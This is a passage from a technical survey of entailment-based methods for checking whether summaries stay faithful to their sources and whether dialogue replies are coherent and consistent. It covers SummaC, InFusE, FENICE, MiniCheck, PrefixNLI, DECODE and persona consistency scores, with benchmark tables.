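The premise may not always be the whole document, either. The copy of the code in RL4LMs truncates the premise so that the pair fits into 500 tokens, so the model would receive only the beginning of a longer article. This may do little harm here, because news articles put the most important facts first, but it would matter for a source that puts its conclusions at the end.

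The choice of training data mattered about as much as the granularity. SummaC-Conv scored 62.4% with a large NLI model trained on SNLI, 73.0% with one trained on MultiNLI, 72.8% with VitaminC, and 74.4% with MultiNLI and VitaminC together. SNLI's photograph captions are evidently too different from news. A model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI reached 71.7%, below MultiNLI alone, although Adversarial NLI had improved Barrantes and Herudek's results on sentence pairs.

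The choice of label mattered much less. With the best NLI model, histograms of entailment scores alone gave 74.4%, and adding contradiction probabilities lowered this to 74.0%. With the model trained only on MultiNLI, adding them raised the result from 72.6% to 73.0%. Histograms of contradiction probabilities alone gave 72.5% with the best model and 72.6% with the MultiNLI model.

In the benchmark, scoring every sentence pair takes about 14 times as long as a single pass over the document. A 33-sentence article and a three-sentence summary need 99 runs of the NLI model, though each run is short.

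### Facts and pronouns that span sentences

Kryściński and colleagues' objection to sentence pairs still applies. Suppose an article contains the sentences "The council approved the new bridge in March" and "Construction will cost £4 million". The summary "In March the council approved a £4 million bridge" is faithful, but neither source sentence entails it. The first doesn't give the cost and the second doesn't mention the council, so both entailment scores should be low, and so should their maximum.

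Pairs of neighbouring sentences would solve this case. In the paper, Laban and colleagues describe separate blocks, with the first and second sentences in one and the third and fourth in the next, so the second and third are never paired. The copied code uses overlapping pairs, which include every two neighbouring sentences. Neither version helps when the two facts are paragraphs apart.

Two-sentence units raised the benchmark score only slightly, from 73.0% to 73.5% with one model and from 74.4% to 74.7% with the other. This probably reflects the summaries more than the method. Kryściński and colleagues observed that the systems of the time mostly paraphrased single sentences or short passages, so there was little fusion to detect. XSumFaith, where the summaries are freer, was among the hardest datasets for both SummaC scorers. Later checkers split the summary into smaller claims, which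 also helps with fused sentences, since different parts of the source can support "the council approved the bridge in March" and "the bridge will cost £4 million".

Pronouns cause errors in both directions. An article might introduce the finance minister and continue "She resigned on Monday". The summary sentence "The finance minister resigned on Monday" is then correct, but the second source sentence alone does not identify her. A good NLI model should label that pair neutral, and the scorer would reject a faithful summary.

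The opposite error arises when a summary copies a sentence but leaves out the one that explains its pronoun. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, give the source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple" and the summary "He eats an apple", which is true only if "he" is John. In a real case, an article on Mount Everest reported that most climbers never reach the summit but do leave their rubbish behind, and "that's why" an Indian army team planned to collect it. One system copied the sentences about failing to reach the summit and about the army team but left out the one about rubbish, so readers would conclude that the team was going because climbers fail.

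Each sentence in that summary is copied from the source, so the source contains an identical sentence that entails it. Every column of the pair matrix would contain a value close to 1, and SummaC-ZS would give the summary a near-perfect score.

Systems that only copy text often produce such summaries. Zhang and colleagues had people examine 1,600 news summaries from 16 of these systems. In 3.9% of the summaries, a pronoun or similar expression referred to something different than in the source, and in 15.4% it had no clear referent. The first group is unfaithful by any definition. Zhang and colleagues count the second as misleading but still entailed, so a strict test of faithfulness would not reject it.

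FactCC takes the whole article as input but scores the summary one sentence at a time, so it missed both problems. Its correlation with the human labels was −0.04 for wrong referents and 0.05 for missing ones. Zhang and colleagues did not test SummaC. Their own detector uses a program to link each pronoun to the person or thing it refers to, first in the article and then in the summary, and compares the results. Of the 32 wrong referents it reported, 28 were real, but it found fewer than half of those that people had marked.

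## Scoring long documents and single claims

Sentence pairing fails when a summary sentence combines facts from different parts of its source, as often happens with long documents. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024), in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*, used shared words to estimate which source sentences each summary sentence draws on. Depending on the dataset, 18% to 48% of summary sentences combined more than one source sentence. Those source sentences were spread over 15 sentences or more in 64% of cases in US government reports and 71% in chemistry papers. Pairing each summary sentence with two neighbouring source sentences would miss most of these cases, but the whole document is usually far longer than the premises NLI models are trained on. Researchers have therefore tried gathering a separate premise for each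 summary sentence and splitting the sentence into smaller claims.

### Building a premise one sentence at a time

Zhang and colleagues call their method InFusE. It scores each summary sentence as follows:

1. Run the NLI model on the summary sentence and every source sentence, in both directions. Add the two entailment scores and rank the source sentences by the total.
2. Use the top source sentence as the premise and note the neutral probability.
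3. Add the next source sentence in the ranking to the premise and run the model again. Repeat for as long as the neutral probability keeps falling.
4. When it stops falling, discard the last addition and return the entailment score of the remaining premise.

The reverse direction in the first step helps to find partial evidence. "Construction will cost £4 million" doesn't entail "In March the council approved a £4 million bridge", but the summary sentence comes close to entailing it. With invented probabilities, the search might go like this:

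| Premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the new bridge in March" | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Adding "Construction will cost £4 million" | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Adding "Residents had opposed an earlier plan" | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The third sentence raises the neutral probability, so InFusE returns 0.91. It tracks the neutral probability because evidence against a sentence matters too. If the article gave the cost as £6 million, adding the sentence with that figure would move probability from neutral to contradiction, and the entailment score would rightly stay low.

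InFusE sets no limit on the number of source sentences, but it can stop too early. If two more sentences help only when used together, adding the first may raise the neutral probability and end the search.

The table gives ROC AUC multiplied by 100. All methods use the same NLI model. "Whole document" means the scorer splits the source into blocks that fit the model and averages their scores.

| Summaries of | Whole document | SummaC-ZS | Five retrieved sentences | InFusE | InFusE with split sentences |
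|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (XSum) | 72.8 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 64.4 | 74.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| Chemistry papers | 50.2 | 54.4 | 50.1 | 54.1 | 59.3 |
| Meetings | 37.1 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| Other scientific papers | 62.8 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 71.4 | 73.9 |
| Government reports | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.7 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| Several news articles at once | 44.8 | 50.2 | 46.6 | 53.2 | 49.4 |
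| **Average** | 58.7 | 63.8 | 62.6 | 65.8 | 66.1 |

InFusE has a small but fairly consistent advantage over SummaC-ZS. On meetings and groups of news articles, however, every method performs close to chance. The last five rows together contain only 563 summaries, so differences within a single row are uncertain. InFusE also needs more computation, since checking both directions doubles the work of the first step.

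### Splitting a sentence into claims

For the last column of the table, a T5 model first split each summary sentence into shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues show why this can help with a summary stating that Lufthansa "has launched a fresh legal challenge" against a pilots' strike that could cancel more than 1,000 flights. The article supports the legal challenge but not the number of flights, and annotators marked the summary unfaithful. When the NLI model compared the full sentence with ten source sentences, none stood out, and the highest entailment score, on a rescaled range, was 0.61. The claim about the legal challenge alone scored 7.81 against the source sentence about Lufthansa's lost appeal, and no more than 0.74 against any other. The claim about the cancelled flights scored no more than 1.74 against any source sentence.

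Scirè, Ghonim and Navigli (2024), in *FENICE*, split summaries further, into atomic claims, which are statements too simple to need further division. GPT-3.5 writes the list of claims, or a small T5 model trained to imitate it does so more cheaply. An NLI model then scores each claim by $e-c$, looking first for a single supporting source sentence and trying longer passages only if that fails:

$$\text{claim score} = \begin{cases} m_1 & \text{if } m_1 \geq 0.8 \\ \max(m_5,\ m_D) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

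Here $m_1$ is the best score with one source sentence as premise, $m_5$ the best with five consecutive sentences, and $m_D$ the score with the whole document. Before finalizing $m_1$, FENICE replaces expressions such as "she" in the best source sentence with other names the document uses for the same person. In one article, the sentence supporting a claim about the rugby player Billy Vunipola referred to him as "the 24-years-old player", and the score was only 0.6 before this replacement.

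Suppose a summary reads "In March the council approved a £4 million bridge, the longest in the county", and the article says nothing about the bridge's length. With invented scores, FENICE would give:

| Claim | Best single sentence | Best longer premise | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved the bridge in March | 0.95 | Not needed | 0.95 |
| The bridge will cost £4 million | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
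| The bridge is the longest in the county | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

FENICE averages the claim scores, so the summary gets 0.64. The split version of InFusE takes the lowest score within a sentence, which here would be 0.04. Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to check biographies written by language models. It reports the share of supported claims, which here would be two thirds. FActScore checks claims against an outside reference such as Wikipedia, so it measures truth more than faithfulness to a given source.

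Scirè and colleagues added the parts of FENICE one at a time and measured balanced accuracy on news summaries from the more recent systems in their benchmark. Comparing single sentences gave 55.9%. Splitting the summary into claims raised this to 58.8%, replacing pronouns and similar expressions raised it to 61.5%, and allowing longer premises raised it to 71.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes in the handling of the source text, although longer premises might have helped less if added first.

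FENICE reached 66.2% on summaries of 26 stories averaging 664 sentences, compared with 61.7% for the NLI scorer by Chen and Eger. An expert took about two hours to read each story before labelling its summaries.

### When splitting adds errors

In InFusE's results, splitting summary sentences gained five points on chemistry papers but lost three on CNN and Daily Mail articles and four on groups of news articles. On average it made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that splitting helps when summary sentences are dense and reworded, but may only add noise when they are short and mostly copied, as in CNN and Daily Mail summaries. This could explain why Glover and colleagues (2022), who tested splitting on those summaries, concluded that it did not work.

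In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) tested splitting on NLI itself by dividing the hypotheses of 1,000 SNLI pairs into atomic claims. They had six language models label both the whole hypothesis and each claim. The combined label was entailment if the premise entailed every claim, contradiction if it contradicted any claim, and neutral otherwise. For all six models, the combined label was 2.3 to 8.5 points less accurate than the label for the whole hypothesis. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.5% to 81.9%.

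Some of the claims made no sense. For example, the splitting model produced "The thing being swept is up" from "The garbage man sweeps up where the can spilled". Each language model first discarded claims it classified as not following from the hypothesis, so such nonsense probably explains only part of the loss. Errors also accumulate across claims. If a model is right about each claim 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six claims in a sentence right only 83% of the time. SNLI hypotheses are short, so splitting them can help little, and the result may be too pessimistic for long summary sentences.

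Requiring support for every part also makes a checker stricter. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system their company sells, which splits claims and has several models check the parts. It caught 77.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 66.6% for one of those models judging each claim whole. But it accepted only 81.9% of supported claims, compared with 89.1% for the single model. Both differences came partly from combining several models, not only from splitting claims. Acceptance of supported claims fell most on claims from Wikipedia. In a sample of errors there, the system had rejected fair paraphrases and claims with a trivial detail missing from the source.

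Splitting can also hide errors, because a scorer never checks a claim that the splitting model leaves out. Scirè and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's claims with lists written by people. GPT-3.5's claims had a precision of 80.1% and a recall of 70.9%, measured by word overlap. Different wording explains some of the mismatch, but the lower recall suggests some content was missing.

### Checkers trained on documents and claims

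Another approach is to train a model on long premises. FactCC did this with errors generated by rules, which covered only a few types of mistake. In *FALSESUM*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) instead trained a T5 model to fill gaps in real news summaries, then withheld the correct phrases so that it would fill them wrongly. "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges", which is false but reads naturally. NLI models trained with 100,000 such examples did better on four benchmarks than models trained with earlier document-length data.

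AlignScore, by Zha and colleagues (2023), is a 355-million-parameter model trained on a wider range of tasks. Its 4.7 million training examples come from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrasing and fact-checking, all recast as judging whether one text supports another. It compares each summary sentence with large blocks of the source and returns one score for the summary. On the benchmark that Scirè and colleagues used, AlignScore averaged 71.5%, compared with 72.7% for FENICE using claims from GPT-3.5 and 70.0% for FENICE using claims from T5. It scored only 61.3% on the long stories.

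*MiniCheck* (2024), by Tang, Laban and Durrett, trains a model with 770 million parameters on synthetic examples written by GPT-4. These include realistic errors and claims that a reader can verify only by combining several sentences. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at about one four-hundredth of the cost. The training is meant to teach it to check every fact in a claim, which reduces the need to split the claim into separate facts first. Guardrails AI's *Hallucinations, Fact checking, Entailment and all that. What does it all mean?* recommends giving whole sentences to the later Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, this seven-billion-parameter version learned from synthetic data written by Llama 3.1 405B.

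The leaderboard tests how well models judge whether a document supports a claim. A model's score is its average balanced accuracy across 11 human-labelled datasets. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports that the seven-billion-parameter model once ranked first, with 77.4%. By 15 November 2026, the six highest published averages ran from 77.8% to 79.5%, so neither AlignScore nor any version of MiniCheck was among them. The top five were all "decision models", which answer closed questions with probabilities instead of generating text. The leader, which has 27 billion parameters, also comes from Bespoke Labs.

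These newer models have raised the best published average by only about two points. Hobbs and Hinson calculate a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for their system's score of 79.5%, so the order of the top few systems means little. The average also hides large differences between datasets. The six leading systems all score about 90% on checking individual steps of reasoning but only about 60% on answers to experts' questions.

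MiniCheck also scored slightly below a newer checker in *InFi-Check* (2026). It averaged 81.4 over six datasets, while the newer checker, built on Qwen3-8B, averaged 83.7. A version trained on the same data but built on Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 77.5, so the difference between base models was larger than the difference between MiniCheck and the newer checker.

### Judging an unfinished sentence

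A language model writes one token at a time, but an ordinary NLI model can check the result only once a sentence is complete. Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, define entailment for unfinished text. A source entails the beginning of a text if it would entail at least one sensible completion of that text. If the source is about a former goalkeeper called Nicky, "Former goalkeeper" passes, but "Former goalkeeper Jeremy" fails before the sentence has a verb.

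Harary and colleagues made labelled examples from texts in which the first unsupported phrase was known. They labelled every beginning that stops before the phrase as entailed and every beginning that includes all of it as not entailed. They left out beginnings that stop partway through the phrase, because the right label is unclear.

The checker, MiniTruePrefixes, is a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters. It was trained first on ordinary entailment and then on unfinished text, with only its last layer changing in the second stage. The training data included summaries written by language models, in which GPT-4 had marked the first unsupported phrase. It also included summaries that GPT-4 wrote with deliberate, subtle errors, such as changing a 120-member parliament to a 170-member one.

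The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for detecting unsupported text. SummEdits contains summaries altered in one place, and RAGTruth contains errors that language models made on their own. The top row is calculated from the share of unsupported examples in each set.

| Method | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every beginning unsupported | 66.7 | 14.4 |
| The same model before training on unfinished text | 69.8 | 27.5 |
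| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | 72.9 | 33.3 |
| MiniTruePrefixes | 78.1 | 47.6 |

The training clearly helps, but an F1 of 47.6 on natural errors still means many missed errors or false alarms. Detection is hardest early in the sentence, with an F1 of 27.0 when less than a third of it was available, although the same model without the extra training scored only 4.9.

Incomplete text was rarely the direct cause of the mistakes that Harary and colleagues examined, explaining one of 30 missed errors and four of 30 false alarms. Ten of the missed errors came from relying on surface cues such as shared words, and 13 of the false alarms came from failing to draw an inference that the source supports. Both weaknesses are also familiar in models that judge complete sentences.

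### A stress test on long documents

A reliable scorer should give similar scores to two summaries that mean the same thing. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested this with 711 summaries of science fiction stories, European human rights judgments and groups of computer science papers. The sources averaged between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each summary in seven ways intended to preserve its accuracy, then compared the scores before and after.

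They tested both SummaC scorers, AlignScore, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, BARTScore and UniEval. BARTScore measures how probable a summarisation model finds the summary given the source, and UniEval has a T5 model answer questions about the summary's quality. MiniCheck received the full document. For the other metrics, a program retrieved the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, along with their neighbours, and kept the highest of the resulting scores.

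The scores changed most on the legal summaries. The table gives each metric's mean score for the original summaries, then the change in that mean after each edit:

| Metric | Original | Synonyms | Shortened | Simplified | Paraphrased | Plainer vocabulary | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
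| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.12 | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.14 | +0.06 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.43 | +0.01 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.44 | −0.06 |

Paraphrasing alone lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, enough to push many summaries below a fixed threshold. MiniCheck and UniEval scores barely changed except on negated summaries. On the stories and scientific papers, no metric's mean score changed by more than 0.07 except under negation.

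The drop in scores on negated summaries, which Mujahid and colleagues count as a weakness, may be mostly correct. GPT-4o was supposed to add negations without changing the meaning, as in "not inexpensive" for "expensive", but in a published example it turned "Data-driven neural solvers learn from observations" into a statement that they do not. An NLI model marked 54% to 68% of the sentences in negated summaries as contradicting the original, compared with at most about 5% for any other edit. The researchers argue that checking single sentences overstates the problem, but many of these summaries are probably false. If so, the lower scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were correct, and AlignScore's mean on the stories should not have risen from 0.18 to 0.20.

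Adding a source sentence to the summary isn't a fair test of a metric that averages over sentences either. Legal summaries average 4.2 sentences, so adding a copied sentence that scores 1 to a summary with a mean score of 0.38 would raise the mean to 0.50, close to the 0.48 that SummaC-ZS gave.

A metric's scores can depend more on how much of the source it receives than on any of the rewording. MiniCheck's mean score for the original legal summaries fell from 0.84 with the full document to 0.53 with retrieved passages, and for the stories it fell from 0.56 to 0.15. People wrote these summaries, so most are presumably faithful, and the lower scores suggest that retrieval missed much of the evidence. Without human labels, though, the higher scores could also mean that MiniCheck is more lenient when it has more text.

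## Scoring dialogue for coherence and contradiction

A faithful summary adds nothing to its source, but a good reply usually adds something to the conversation, so a dialogue scorer can't simply reward entailment. It also needs a clear target, which may be whether a reply fits the conversation, whether it contradicts what the speaker has said, or whether a given document supports it.

Suppose Ana tells Ben that she has just moved to Lyon with her two cats, and Ben asks how the cats are settling in. Here are four possible answers:

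| Ana's answer | NLI label, with her earlier statement as premise | Fits the conversation | Contradicts her | Supported by an article on Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They hid under the bed for a week" | Neutral | Yes | No | No |
| "I have two cats" | Entailment | Barely | No | No |
| "I've never owned a pet" | Contradiction | No | Yes | No |
| "The Rhône flows through Lyon" | Neutral | No | No | Yes |

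The best answer and the least relevant one have the same label, and the only entailed answer tells Ben nothing new.

### What people find coherent

Cervone and Riccardi (2020), in *Is this Dialogue Coherent?*, studied which replies people consider coherent. At each of 1,000 points in transcribed telephone conversations, they collected seven candidates for the next turn: the real one, three from later in the same conversation, and three from other conversations. Five crowdworkers rated every candidate from 1 (not coherent) to 3 (coherent). The real turns averaged 2.6, the later turns 1.8, and the turns from other conversations 1.4.

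Candidate responses were rated higher if they mentioned people or things from earlier in the conversation, or if they were acknowledgements such as "right". An acknowledgement has almost no factual content, so the conversation history should neither entail nor contradict it. Statements were rated lower, probably because many of the random candidates were unrelated statements. Coherence seems to depend more on staying on topic and responding appropriately than on entailment.

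People's replies are also mostly neutral towards facts about the speaker. In Persona-Chat, a widely used collection of conversations, pairs of crowdworkers get to know each other while playing assigned personas, each described in a few sentences such as "I work in retail" and "I love country music". Lee, Choi and Lee (2025), in *MoCoRP*, ran an NLI model on pairs of persona sentences and replies from ConvAI2, a dataset based on Persona-Chat, and found that 84% were neutral. The figure was 72% for MPChat, which comes from Reddit. A reply about music, for example, neither supports nor contradicts a sentence about the speaker's job.

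### Treating the next turn as entailed

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment*, nevertheless used entailment as the sign of a coherent reply. Their scorer takes the conversation so far as the premise and the reply as the hypothesis. To train it, they built a dataset called InferConvAI from Persona-Chat, without asking anyone to label the pairs:

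| Label | Source of the hypotheses | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Turns that really came next | 218,200 |
| Neutral | Random turns from other conversations, and generic replies such as "I don't know" | 579,500 |
| Contradiction | Random words from the conversation strung together, plus contradictions from MultiNLI | 261,900 |

This gave 1.1 million pairs, but the labels no longer have their usual meaning. "They hid under the bed for a week" would count as entailed because it came next. Neutral replies are irrelevant or empty, and many of the contradictions are just scrambled words. A model could classify those by their grammar without using the conversation.

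Dziri and colleagues tested two models on replies that four dialogue systems wrote for 150 conversations from Reddit and 150 from OpenSubtitles, a collection of film and television subtitles. Human raters judged the replies on a four-point scale, and their majority votes determined the labels. BERT's accuracy was 0.553 on Reddit and 0.498 on OpenSubtitles, and the other model did worse on both. Random guessing among three labels would give 0.33. Always choosing the most common label might do much better, but the paper doesn't report how common that label was.

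Human raters gave the highest scores to replies that BERT labelled entailment, followed by those labelled contradiction and then those labelled neutral. Dziri and colleagues explain that the models often label off-topic replies neutral, and raters dislike such replies. The models are likely to do this because most neutral examples in their training data have nothing to do with the conversation. A formula such as $e-c$, which ranks neutral above contradiction, would therefore put these two groups in the wrong order.

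The paper concludes that its approach correlates reasonably well with human judgement, but its table of correlations covers only metrics based on embeddings. The strongest correlation, −0.404 on OpenSubtitles, is for the distance between the vectors of the reply and the previous turn. It is negative because replies at a greater distance tend to get lower ratings. The evidence for the NLI score is the accuracies and a chart of ratings by label.

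### Adding up labels over several turns

Lee, Lee and Gan (2022), in *Improving Contextual Coherence in Variational Personalized and Empathetic Dialogue Agents*, compare the reply with each earlier turn separately. Their Utterance Entailment score is

$$\text{UE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} r(x_i, y)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_M$ are the earlier turns and $y$ is the reply. The rating $r$ is +1 if a BERT model trained on SNLI finds entailment, −1 if it finds contradiction, and 0 if it finds neither.

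A sum allows an entailment to cancel a contradiction. Suppose a reply follows three turns. If one turn entails it, one contradicts it and one is neutral, the reply scores 0, the same as a reply that is neutral towards all three. The scores are equal even though the first reply may contradict what its speaker said earlier and the second may be a perfect answer.

The score also ignores who is speaking. If Ben says "I have no children" and Ana replies "I have two children", both can be right, but a model that assumes the two sentences describe the same person will find a contradiction. Training on SNLI's contradiction labels encourages this assumption. A reply that repeats the previous turn word for word would probably score +1.

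In tests of eight systems on two datasets, average scores ranged from 0.0002 to 0.1257. The highest average means only about one more entailment than contradiction in every eight replies. On ConvAI2, the better of the two new systems scored 0.0906, more than double the 0.0406 of the system it was based on. The difference is one extra net entailment in 20 replies.

Four graduates compared the replies of those two systems for coherence. They preferred the new system in 44% of cases and the old one in 11%, with the rest tied. Lee and colleagues conclude that the score correlates positively with human judgement, but they give no coefficient. Most of the difference in scores is between older networks and systems built on GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Raters may have preferred the GPT-2 systems for many reasons unrelated to entailment.

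### Contradictions between personal facts

Looking only for contradictions avoids the problem of neutral replies. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset built for this purpose from Persona-Chat. Crowdworkers converted each of 10,832 persona sentences into a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then assigned triples to conversation turns based on matching words or high word similarity.

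The triples determine the labels. Two sentences with the same triple count as entailment, and the other labels come mainly from rules about which triples conflict:

| Relation between the triples | One sentence | The other sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent facts | "My vehicle is older model car" | "I have pets" | Neutral |
| Opposite attitudes | "I really do not enjoy preparing food for myself" | "I like to cook with food I grow in my garden" | Contradiction |
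| Incompatible values | "Height is missing from my stature" | "I am 7 foot tall" | Contradiction |
| Different numbers | "I have a brother and 3 sisters" | "I have a brother and four sisters" | Contradiction |

Contradiction here includes pairs of statements that the same person is unlikely to make, even if both could be true. "I'm a lawyer" counts as contradicting "I'm a doctor", although a few people are both. This suits chatbots, since users would find such a pair jarring, but it differs from the usual definition in NLI. Entailment is also unusual, because two sentences with the same triple entail each other by definition. A model therefore can't learn from the dataset that a specific statement entails a general one but not the reverse.

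The dataset has 310,110 training pairs. For the test set, crowdworkers checked the labels, and Welleck and colleagues kept the 12,376 pairs for which at least two of three workers agreed with the rule. The best model reached 92.45% on those pairs. A second model, InferSent, reached 89.96% when trained on the new dataset but only 47.03% when trained on SNLI. The different definitions probably explain some of that gap, but the gap is another reason to doubt Utterance Entailment, which depends on an SNLI model. A hypothesis-only baseline reached 51.52%, against 34.96% for always giving the most common label, so the label can be partly predicted from the second sentence alone.

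### Contradictions in open conversation

Many contradictions don't fit into a list of personal facts. In one conversation, a chatbot said it was a stay-at-home mom and, when asked about its children, replied that it had none yet. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called DECODE to cover such cases. Crowdworkers read part of a conversation and continued it so that the last turn contradicted something the same speaker had said. They also marked the turns involved in the contradiction.

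The workers wrote 17,713 contradictory conversations. Three other people checked some of them, and the test and development sets contain only the 4,121 that all three confirmed. The researchers added an equal number of conversations without contradictions. They also collected 764 conversations between people and chatbots, half of which end with the chatbot contradicting itself.

Their detectors have only two labels, contradiction and no contradiction, so a neutral reply costs nothing. One version reads the entire history as a single premise. The other pairs the last turn $u_n$ with each earlier turn by the same speaker and takes the highest probability of contradiction:

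$$\text{score} = \max_{u_i \in S} \; c(u_i, u_n)$$

Here $S$ contains only that speaker's turns, so Ben's remark about having no children can't count against Ana. Taking the maximum also prevents an entailment from cancelling a contradiction and shows which turn caused it.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for detectors based on RoBERTa, where guessing would get 50%:

| Training data | Input | Contradictions written by people | Conversations with chatbots |
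|---|---|---|---|
| DECODE | Whole history | 96.85 | 70.03 |
| DECODE | Pairs of turns | 93.19 | 84.69 |
| Dialogue NLI | Pairs of turns | 76.54 | 75.26 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | Pairs of turns | 81.59 | 70.52 |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | Pairs of turns | 77.40 | 73.17 |

The whole-history detector did better than the pairwise detector on conversations that resembled its training data, but much worse on conversations with real chatbots. To find out why, Nie and colleagues removed the contradicted turns from the test conversations, so that the last turn no longer contradicted anything. The whole-history detector recognised this only 34.4% of the time, compared with 78.4% for the pairwise detector. It had evidently learned to recognise the kind of sentence workers write when asked for a contradiction.

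Contradictions are much rarer in ordinary use than in a balanced test. In the full conversations with chatbots, people marked only 381 of 8,933 turns as contradictory. The pairwise detector found 74.28% of them, but its precision was 23.94%, so about 283 of its nearly 1,200 warnings were correct. A developer could use it to block suspicious replies if there were plenty of alternatives, but not to count contradictions.

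The detector is more useful for comparing chatbots. Its average score for each chatbot had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the share of turns that people marked as contradictory. False alarms matter less for this purpose because they distort the ranking only if some chatbots cause more of them than others.

Pairing turns can also miss contradictions when a turn's meaning depends on context outside the pair. If Ben asks "Do you have any children?" and Ana answers "No", her answer is unclear without his question. When she later mentions her daughter, the detector compares that turn only with the word "No", which doesn't contradict it on its own.

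*CLASH* (2026) found that NLI has a similar weakness on policy documents. An NLI model that compared isolated pairs of sentences had F1 scores of 0.611, 0.469 and 0.330 on three collections, while a two-stage system using language models scored 0.840, 0.869 and 0.921. The NLI model missed nearly all contradictions about authority or timing, which depend on the rest of the document. When a language model was given each whole document and asked for every contradiction within it, it found more than 90%, but fewer than 14% of those it reported were real. The results suggest that a detector should compare specific passages but also use their context.

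### Persona consistency in language models

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites studies in which language models failed to maintain assigned personas while collaborating, debating or chatting. Researchers often measure persona consistency with the C score, which *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation* (Jun and Lee, 2025) traces to Madotto and colleagues (2019). The C score uses the same arithmetic as Utterance Entailment but compares the reply with each persona sentence instead of each earlier turn.

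The C score therefore has the same flaw. A reply that agrees with three persona sentences and contradicts a fourth scores 2, while a reply that agrees with one and contradicts none scores 1. The score favours systems that mention their persona as often as possible. In the *MoCoRP* experiments, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned three language models in the same way. Qwen2, the smallest with half a billion parameters, had the highest C score, 21.20, but its replies shared the fewest words with the human-written replies. Mistral, with seven billion parameters, scored 18.57, and Llama 3, with eight billion, scored 17.35.

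Jun and Lee report the share of contradictions as a separate figure. They had four language models write conversations between characters whose personas were either all positive in tone or all negative:

| Model | C score, negative personas | C score, positive personas | Contradictions, negative personas | Contradictions, positive personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.444 | 0.428 | 14.71% | 9.83% |
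| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.520 | 0.452 | 13.48% | 8.84% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.778 | 0.595 | 9.93% | 5.78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.423 | 0.465 | 13.57% | 7.58% |

For three of the four models, the C score is higher for the conversations with negative personas, although these contain far more contradictions. In these conversations, the characters mentioned their personas more often, so they both agreed with them and contradicted them more often. GPT-4o judged the conversations with positive personas more consistent for all four models.

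C scores from different papers may not be comparable. Lee and colleagues define the score by whether the reply entails the persona sentence, while *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) defines it by whether the persona sentence entails the reply. "I'm taking my dog to the beach" entails "I have a dog", but the reverse isn't true because the persona sentence doesn't mention a beach. The choice may matter less for a model trained on Dialogue NLI, whose entailment labels don't depend on direction. The NLI model also makes mistakes, and the one in *Persona-Aware Alignment* was 84.1% accurate on English conversations from Persona-Chat and 82.3% on Baidu-Persona-Chat.

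Bao, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Eval4Sim*, avoid rewarding ever more entailment by comparing simulated conversations with human ones. They first compute

$$\text{naturalness} = 0.565\,F + 0.126\,(1-P) + 0.309\,(1-S)$$

Here $F$ measures how well each turn follows from the previous one, counting entailment as 1, neutral as 0.5 and contradiction as 0. $P$ is the share of pairs in which a turn contradicts the speaker's persona, and $S$ is the share in which it contradicts one of the speaker's own recent turns. A contradiction counts towards $P$ or $S$ only if the NLI model gives it a probability of at least 0.7. The weights reflect how much each term varies among human conversations.

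The final score depends on the distance from the human average in either direction:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{|\text{simulated}-\text{human}|}{\text{human}}$$

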